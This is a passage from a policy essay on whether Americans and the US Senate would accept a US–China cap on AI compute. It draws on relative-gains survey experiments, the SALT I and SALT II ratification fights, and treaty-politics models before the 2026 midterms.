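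We can't tell from the trade experiments how many Americans have a k below these limits. The formula implies that anyone in Yeung and Quek's experiment who still favoured the deal after reading that China would gain "significantly" more had a k below V/(W − V). If she imagined that China would gain twice as much, her k was below 1, and she might or might not accept parity. If she imagined a gain ten times as large, her k was below about 0.11, and she would accept any of the three caps.

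Beliefs about the danger matter at least as much as k. If the cap is worth 6 units of safety instead of 12, the benefits of the 40-to-20 cap only just match its losses, and anyone with k above zero refuses it. If it is worth 24, the highest k at which someone would still support the 40-to-20 cap triples to 3. The limit rises to 2 for parity and about 1.9 for the cap that puts China ahead.

Halving the value of compute has the same effect on these limits as doubling the safety. This could matter in the United States, where many people doubt that more AI would make them better off. According to a summary on the page of the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Affordability vs. Accountability*, half of Americans call AI a critical threat to the country's vital interests over the next decade, and the Council's survey report is titled "Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks". Someone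 who would welcome fewer data centres loses little if a cap reduces their number. But people who call AI a "critical threat" may be thinking of lost jobs or Chinese cyberattacks, and a cap on training would do little to prevent job losses and might seem to make the cyberattacks worse.

Distrust, by contrast, makes a cap less attractive. If a respondent thinks there is only an even chance that China will comply, and that the cap is useless if it doesn't, the expected safety benefit falls from 12 units to 6. The 40-to-20 cap is then worth nothing even to a person with a k of zero. About three-quarters of Americans don't trust the Chinese government to keep an agreement on AI, so distrust could be enough to defeat a cap even if Americans didn't care about relative gains. Inspection could restore some of the lost units.

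Attitudes to risk are another obstacle. Yeung and Quek mention the finding from prospect theory that people take more risks when they face a loss than when they stand to gain. Americans are used to their lead and a cap would certainly reduce it, while an AI catastrophe is uncertain and nobody has experienced one. People facing a sure loss tend to gamble to avoid it, which here means going on without a cap. Supporters of a cap could try to shift the reference point by describing safety as something Americans have now and would lose in a race. Whether that would work for AI is unknown.

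### What each motive predicts for the three caps

If the three caps provide the same safety, a person's motive decides which one she prefers. The table ranks them from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) for people who each care about only one thing:

| What the person cares about | 40–20 | 20–20 | 30–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest lead over China | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The most compute for Americans | 1 | 3 | 2 |
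| Equal allowances | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Keeping China too weak to threaten the United States | 1 | 2 | 3 |

People who want a lead and people who fear a threat rank the three caps in the same order. A poll on these caps could therefore distinguish the two groups only if it also varied the rival, as Rousseau did.

A cap that puts China ahead would probably be less popular than parity, and this prediction has the most data behind it. In Brutger and Rathbun's experiment, tariff deals that required more of the United States had about 20 points less support than equal deals. Americans also disliked getting the smaller share in Gottfried and Trager's experiment on a dispute with Russia, which resembles an AI agreement more than a tariff does because it concerns security and involves a rival. The 1990 poll on Japan also supports the prediction. All three are analogies, so the 20-point difference for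 tariffs is not an estimate for compute.

The people in the second row, who want the most compute for Americans, are an exception to this prediction. They would rather have 30 units and come second than have 20 and be level. No experiment has offered Americans that choice with stated amounts on both sides, so any estimate of this group's size is pure extrapolation.

There is less evidence for comparing the 40-to-20 cap with parity. The tariff deals that favoured the United States were about as popular as the equal ones, which suggests that the two caps would be about equally popular. But in those deals the partner made the larger cut, whereas under a 40-to-20 cap the United States makes the whole cut and still ends up ahead. The cap would therefore look favourable to respondents who focus on the allowances and very unfavourable to those who focus on the cuts.

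The available data are not enough to predict how many people would accept any of the three caps. That depends on how much they value safety, which no trade experiment measured, and no AI poll has had respondents weigh safety against a specific compute ratio.

### Higher stakes than trade

Resistance to a cap could be stronger than resistance to a trade deal, because AI matters for security as well as income. Yeung and Quek review the argument that concern about relative gains is weaker in economic matters than in security, but grows in trade when people think the partner is a threat or could turn wealth into military power. They cite Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield, who found that free trade was more common within military alliances than between them. That study concerns governments, but there is also evidence about the public. Rousseau found that relative gains weigh more in questions about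 security, and Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro found that many Americans were keenest to restrict trade when a rich enemy gained more. Most Americans may not see China as an enemy, but it comes closer to this description than any other large trading partner.

Rousseau asked about an agreement that would bring small gains to America and major gains to a foreign partner. People were more likely to support it when the partner was Russia or Canada than when it was China or Japan. Fear of attack can't explain this order well, because Russia had far more nuclear weapons than China, but fear of an economic rival can. That fear persisted in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs surveys of spring 2026, in which 56 per cent said the greater threat from China was its growing economic power. Computing power serves both the economy and the armed forces, so a cap that favours China could trouble people who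 fear being overtaken and people who fear an attack.

Americans may also feel little reluctance to reject a cap, because doing so, like rejecting a win-win trade deal, takes nothing away from China. Respondents who believe that an AI race endangers everyone might be more reluctant, but nobody has tested whether Americans think of a cap as protecting Chinese people too.

However, higher security stakes make both the gap and avoiding conflict matter more. In the Chicago Council's 2025 survey, 58 per cent of Americans called keeping the technological edge a very important goal in relations with China, and 62 per cent said the same of avoiding a military conflict. Keeping the edge ranked first among Republicans, at 68 per cent, and avoiding conflict ranked first among Democrats, at 71 per cent. Sagatelova and Guha found that voters' main worries about China were cyberattacks and economic dependence.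 Stronger Chinese AI might make cyberattacks worse, but so might an unrestricted race.

Security stakes would increase resistance only if they raised people's fear of China's share faster than their fear of the technology itself. If they double the k of the person at 0.4 to 0.8, she no longer accepts parity or a Chinese lead. If they also double the value she places on safety, from 12 to 24, she accepts all three caps again. American Compass's respondents gave some sign of both fears in their reasons for wanting a ban on chip sales.

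Parity may also be harder to accept in AI than in trade. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, racing is most likely to be the only stable outcome when the two states are nearly level, because either could win by cutting corners. A voter who reasons this way would see a large American lead as protection against cheating, and a 20-to-20 cap would remove that lead. Finke expects AI to keep improving under a cap, so with equal compute the country with the better algorithms would lead. Unlike an equal split of tariff cuts, an equal split of compute could therefore turn into a Chinese lead even if both countries keep the agreement.

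## Whether public opposition would stop an agreement

Even if Americans dislike a compute cap that favours China, their government might still sign it. Public dislike would prevent an agreement only if it kept the president from accepting the cap or Congress from approving it. No government has signed a compute cap, but American presidents have been signing limits on nuclear weapons with a rival since 1963, and one of those agreements gave the rival a higher limit.

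### SALT I and the Soviet lead in launchers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements in 1972, together known as SALT I. One, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The table uses figures from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
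|---|---|---|
| Silos on land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launch tubes on submarines, 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most launch tubes allowed on submarines | 710 | 950 |

The agreement's protocol, reprinted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, limited the United States to 710 submarine tubes and the Soviet Union to 950. Either side could add tubes only by dismantling older launchers. The overall ratio of American to Soviet launchers was about 0.73, close to the 0.75 of the hypothetical cap that gives the United States 30 units of compute and China 40.

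Congress approved the agreement by 88 votes to 2 in the Senate and 329 to 7 in the House. Every House seat was up for election that November, so very few members can have expected voters to punish them for accepting a Soviet lead in launchers.

The comparison with compute is limited because the Soviet Union already had more launchers and the agreement let the United States keep all of its own, whereas a cap at parity would take away the current American lead. The Americans were also ahead in ways that the launcher count missed, such as missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018, *The Ratification Premium*). A president who signed a cap that favoured China would probably make a similar argument about American algorithms.

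The pressure over the Soviet lead came mostly from politicians. Just before the Moscow summit, Nixon told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that the priority was to "talk to the hawks". He wanted to win over individual senators and influential people on the right. The most important was Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State. The White House backed Jackson's amendment demanding equality in any later agreement, and Jackson accepted Nixon's promise to fix the imbalance next time. Congress tolerated the unequal limit as a temporary measure but made equality the standard for its successor.

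### SALT II and the fall in public support

SALT II, which the two governments signed in June 1979, met that standard on paper. According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, it limited each side to a total of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. In a debate in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979), a supporter praised the treaty for ending the Soviet numerical advantage, while an opponent said that it only appeared equal and failed Jackson's test. Opponents could point to Soviet heavy missiles and to a Soviet bomber that they thought the treaty restricted too little. Opponents of an equal compute cap could likewise point to whatever it left out, such as hidden chips.

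Polls in Platt's 1982 RAND paper, *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, do show the public turning against the SALT II agreement.

| NBC News/Associated Press poll, 1979 | Favour the treaty | Oppose it | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 72% | 19% | 8% |
| July | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| September | 43% | 50% | 7% |

Americans continued to support arms control in general even as their support for the treaty on offer fell. In Harris polls from 1977 to 1979, between 67 and 80 per cent favoured an agreement with the Soviet Union, and in late 1980, 83 per cent called one vital. A review of polls, *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism*, describes a similar split, with most people still favouring ties with Moscow in principle while growing minorities had doubts.

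Support had fallen by 22 of the 29 points by July, before the August news of a Soviet brigade in Cuba and well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December. During those months the treaty went from an idea to a written text, and the Senate fight over it began in earnest.

Gallup's figures suggest that, on balance, the people who learned about the treaty in the year after March 1979 opposed it. That month, 27 per cent were informed about the treaty and in favour, 9 per cent were informed and opposed, and 9 per cent were informed and had no opinion. A year later the shares were 26, 26 and 9 per cent. These are presumably shares of the whole sample, since they don't add up to 100, so the informed public grew from 45 to 61 per cent. The share in favour barely changed, while the share opposed almost tripled.

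Americans may have learned about the SALT treaty from its opponents. In 1977 about a third had never heard of SALT, and in January 1979 a large majority couldn't say which countries were negotiating. Platt thinks that Jackson and groups such as the Committee on the Present Danger, which warned of Soviet superiority, influenced public opinion, but he also describes a wider change of mood. In July 1978 more Americans wanted to be as strong as the Soviet Union than wanted to be stronger. By October 1979, 49 per cent wanted to be stronger and 43 per cent equal. An equal treaty therefore suited public opinion better in 1978 than in 1979, though we can't tell from the polls how much of the change politicians caused.

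Platt puts much of the blame on President Jimmy Carter's administration, which presented SALT II as a modest step towards a better treaty, whereas Nixon had called SALT I vital. In Grieco's formula, Carter's officials played down V, the American gain, which gave people less reason to overlook the gap.

Even so, the Senate came close to approving the treaty. According to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*, Alan Cranston, the majority whip, counted 50 senators for the treaty or leaning that way, 30 against or leaning against, and 20 undecided. With all 100 voting, Carter needed 67, so he had to win over 17 of the undecided. The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, believes the treaty would have passed in the middle or at the end of August, when the public was about evenly split. Carter gave up on it only after the invasion of Afghanistan.

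The United States kept to the limits in SALT II for years after the treaty had failed and most of the public had rejected it. In November 1980, 64 per cent of Americans agreed with Ronald Reagan, who had just won the presidency, that the treaty should be scrapped and negotiations started again. Yet Reagan observed its terms, as Carter had, on condition that the Soviet Union did too, and the United States dropped that commitment only in 1986.

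### What presidents pay for ratification

Kreps and colleagues explain the fate of such treaties with a formal model and four historical cases, and leave voters out of the model altogether. Each politician in it wants money for other purposes and a large share of some contested international good, which depends on the two countries' relative military effort:

U = (1 − m) + g × m/(m + f)

Here m is the share of resources that the politician's own country spends on the military, f is the rival's share, and g is how much the politician values the contested good. Hawks have a high g.

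Suppose, for illustration, that the United States spends 0.4 and its rival 0.2. If both halve their spending, the United States still gets two-thirds of the good and saves 0.2, so hawks and doves both gain. If instead only the United States cuts, to 0.2, it saves the same amount but its share falls to a half. The deal is then worth 0.2 − g/6, where g is the value a person places on the whole good, so only people with a g below 1.2 accept it. Under this model, hawks would accept a compute cap that keeps today's ratio and reject one that requires parity, although the model leaves out the danger of AI itself.

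Senators also learn little about whether a treaty is safe from a very dovish president's signature, because such a president would like to cut weapons whether or not the rival complies. They learn more from a hawk's signature. To reassure the Senate, a dove needs the endorsement of a hawkish senator who knows the subject, and usually gets it by agreeing to military spending that the treaty doesn't cover. Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator from Georgia, wanted the defence budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 per cent in return for his support for SALT II, and Carter moved from 3 per cent to about 4. Barack Obama committed $85 billion over ten years to modernising nuclear weapons to get New START, his 2010 treaty with Russia, through the Senate. Nixon also agreed to a new submarine and a bomber, but Kissinger said the administration had been determined to take those steps anyway.

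Congress eventually approved 13 of the 15 agreements with Moscow that Kreps and colleagues list. Democrats had signed the other two. The sample is small, and the researchers chose their four cases to compare presidents of different parties, so the evidence that doves must concede more to win approval is stronger than the evidence of how much more.

The Senate also resisted New START, even though the public liked it. In December 2010 a majority of Americans supported the treaty, although 83 per cent had heard little or nothing about it, yet it came close to failing and passed by only 71 to 26. The Senate also came close to approving SALT II while the public was turning against it.

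A compute cap might need similar concessions to hawkish senators, which could defeat the cap's purpose. If the cap covered only the training of AI systems, these senators might ask for more computing power to run military AI. A president can also avoid the Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties by submitting an executive agreement to both chambers, which needs only ordinary majorities. Nixon did this with the Interim Agreement.

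### What voters notice and whom they follow

A senator who backs an unpopular agreement is at risk only if voters notice and care. *Trade Policy is Back in the News* (Guisinger 2020) reports that voters did little of either on trade. In a large 2006 election survey, 31 per cent of respondents correctly identified their senators' votes on a free trade agreement with Central America, compared with 58 per cent for Iraq and 54 per cent for the minimum wage. Agreeing with an incumbent senator about Iraq raised the probability of voting for that senator by 30 percentage points, while agreeing about the trade deal raised it by 5.

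An AI agreement with China would get far more attention than the trade agreement with Central America did, so the 5 points are probably a low estimate for it. Most Americans also already worry about AI, whereas most were not worried about trade in 2006.

Voters who pay attention to an issue may still not hold leaders to their promises. Guisinger found that in 2014 a pro-trade message from John McCain, a former Republican presidential candidate, could move both his supporters and his opponents. By 2017 trade had become a partisan subject. That autumn she surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans before and after President Trump's trip to China. His followers reacted strongly to what he said about trade, but not to accusations that he had broken his promise of more protection against China.

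If the same holds for AI, poll results on a compute cap depend partly on what leaders are arguing at the time. Republicans who oppose a cap now might accept it if Trump proposed it, and Democrats might then trust it less. But Guisinger studied trade, on which most people have no strong views. People may be less willing to follow a leader on AI if they fear losing their jobs or lives to it.

### When the rival gives less in return

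A president might also fear a backlash at home if the United States conceded more than China did. Researchers tested this in April and May 2023 with parallel survey experiments on 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese. Respondents imagined a trade war in 2025 that was costly to both countries. One country, chosen at random, removed tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods. The other then removed tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion, $50 billion or none of the first country's goods. Respondents said whether they approved of how their own country had handled the situation. The table shows the share of Americans who approved.

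| Who moved first | $150 billion in return | $100 billion | $50 billion | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 77% | 79% | 63% | 60% |
| China | 67% | 72% | 69% | 45% |

Approval was 16 points lower when China gave back only half of what the United States had conceded than when China matched the concession (p < 0.0001). This backlash against a larger Chinese gain was somewhat bigger than the 11-point fall in approval for Yeung and Quek's trade deal, but 63 per cent still approved.

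Americans minded unequal terms much less when the United States was responding to a Chinese concession, even though it gave $50 billion more than it received either way. When China had moved first, approval was about 5 points lower if the United States gave back $150 billion than if it gave back $100 billion, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). For a compute cap, this suggests that a visible first move by China, such as opening its data centres to inspectors, could make unequal terms easier to accept, though no one has tested this.

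Approval was also no higher when the United States came out ahead of China by returning $50 billion than when it matched China's $100 billion. Of the 50 Americans who disapproved of the $50 billion response and gave a clear reason, 32 wrote about unequal or unfair treatment.

The experiment probably understates the backlash that a president would face over AI. Removing a tariff ends a burden that the experiment's text described as mutual, while a compute cap imposes a new one. The text also named no president or party and included no opponent calling the deal a surrender.

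### Limits that leaders anticipate

The strongest reply to this is that public opinion affects agreements before the Senate votes on them. Presidents may not propose agreements they expect to be unpopular, so the treaties that reach the Senate are the ones that had a chance of passing. Experiments on politicians support part of this argument. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that Israeli members of parliament were more willing to use military force when the public favoured it. British MPs who saw a poll on their country's military presence in the South China Sea gave opinions closer to the public's than MPs who had not.

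To assess how much public support matters, Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, compared more than 500 opinion surveys with government decisions on four arms control initiatives, including SALT I and SALT II. In his account, support below 50 per cent rarely influences decisions. A popular president can defy a majority of 50 to 59 per cent, but doing so gives opponents material for a "counter-attack". Support of 60 to 69 per cent influences policy even against powerful officials, and support of 70 to 79 per cent also deters opponents from challenging the decision.

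On this scale, a modest fall in support like the one in Yeung and Quek's experiment could do an unequal cap a lot of harm. A cap that started at 75 per cent would no longer deter its opponents, and one that started at 55 per cent would have too little support to have much influence. But four initiatives are a small basis for such exact thresholds, and SALT II doesn't fit them well. In April 1979, 72 per cent of Americans favoured the treaty, and its opponents attacked it anyway. Carter's poor campaign could explain this, since Graham also holds that a campaign's skill matters. A more likely explanation is that the 72 per cent knew almost nothing about the treaty. Support for a compute cap in a first poll could be just as soft.

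Graham disagrees with Platt about where public opinion comes from. He found that attitudes to arms control were stable and shaped more by events in the news than by pressure from politicians. If he is right, an AI disaster or a Chinese breach of an agreement would change public opinion more than pressure from politicians would.

In the formal model of *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), a hawk can renegotiate an agreement after an election more easily than a dove, because a hawk's threat to walk away is believable. When voters choose the candidate who would do better in future talks, a hawkish leader may reject a deal before the election even if it would benefit both countries. Hawks may therefore find a treaty easier to ratify, as Kreps and colleagues argue, but have less reason to sign one before an election.

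### Trump, China and the midterms

As of early October 2026, Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times. This relative-gains argument is strongest against a slowdown that binds only the United States. A cap that also bound China would answer part of it, unless the cap shifted the ratio of American to Chinese compute in China's favour.

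Public opinion does not obviously explain the president's position, since most people in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of his handling of AI, and more of them cared about human control of AI than about competition with China. His argument may still matter a lot in the Senate, because a treaty would need Republican votes and Republican voters are the most likely to follow him. If he changed his mind, hawks would find his signature more reassuring than a Democrat's because he has a record of hostility to limits.

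The midterm elections are on 3 November, so no newly elected Congress has taken a position on a cap. Candidates in several major races are arguing about data centres, which may be built near voters' homes. Voters who want fewer of them have a reason to welcome a limit on American compute, regardless of how much China is allowed.
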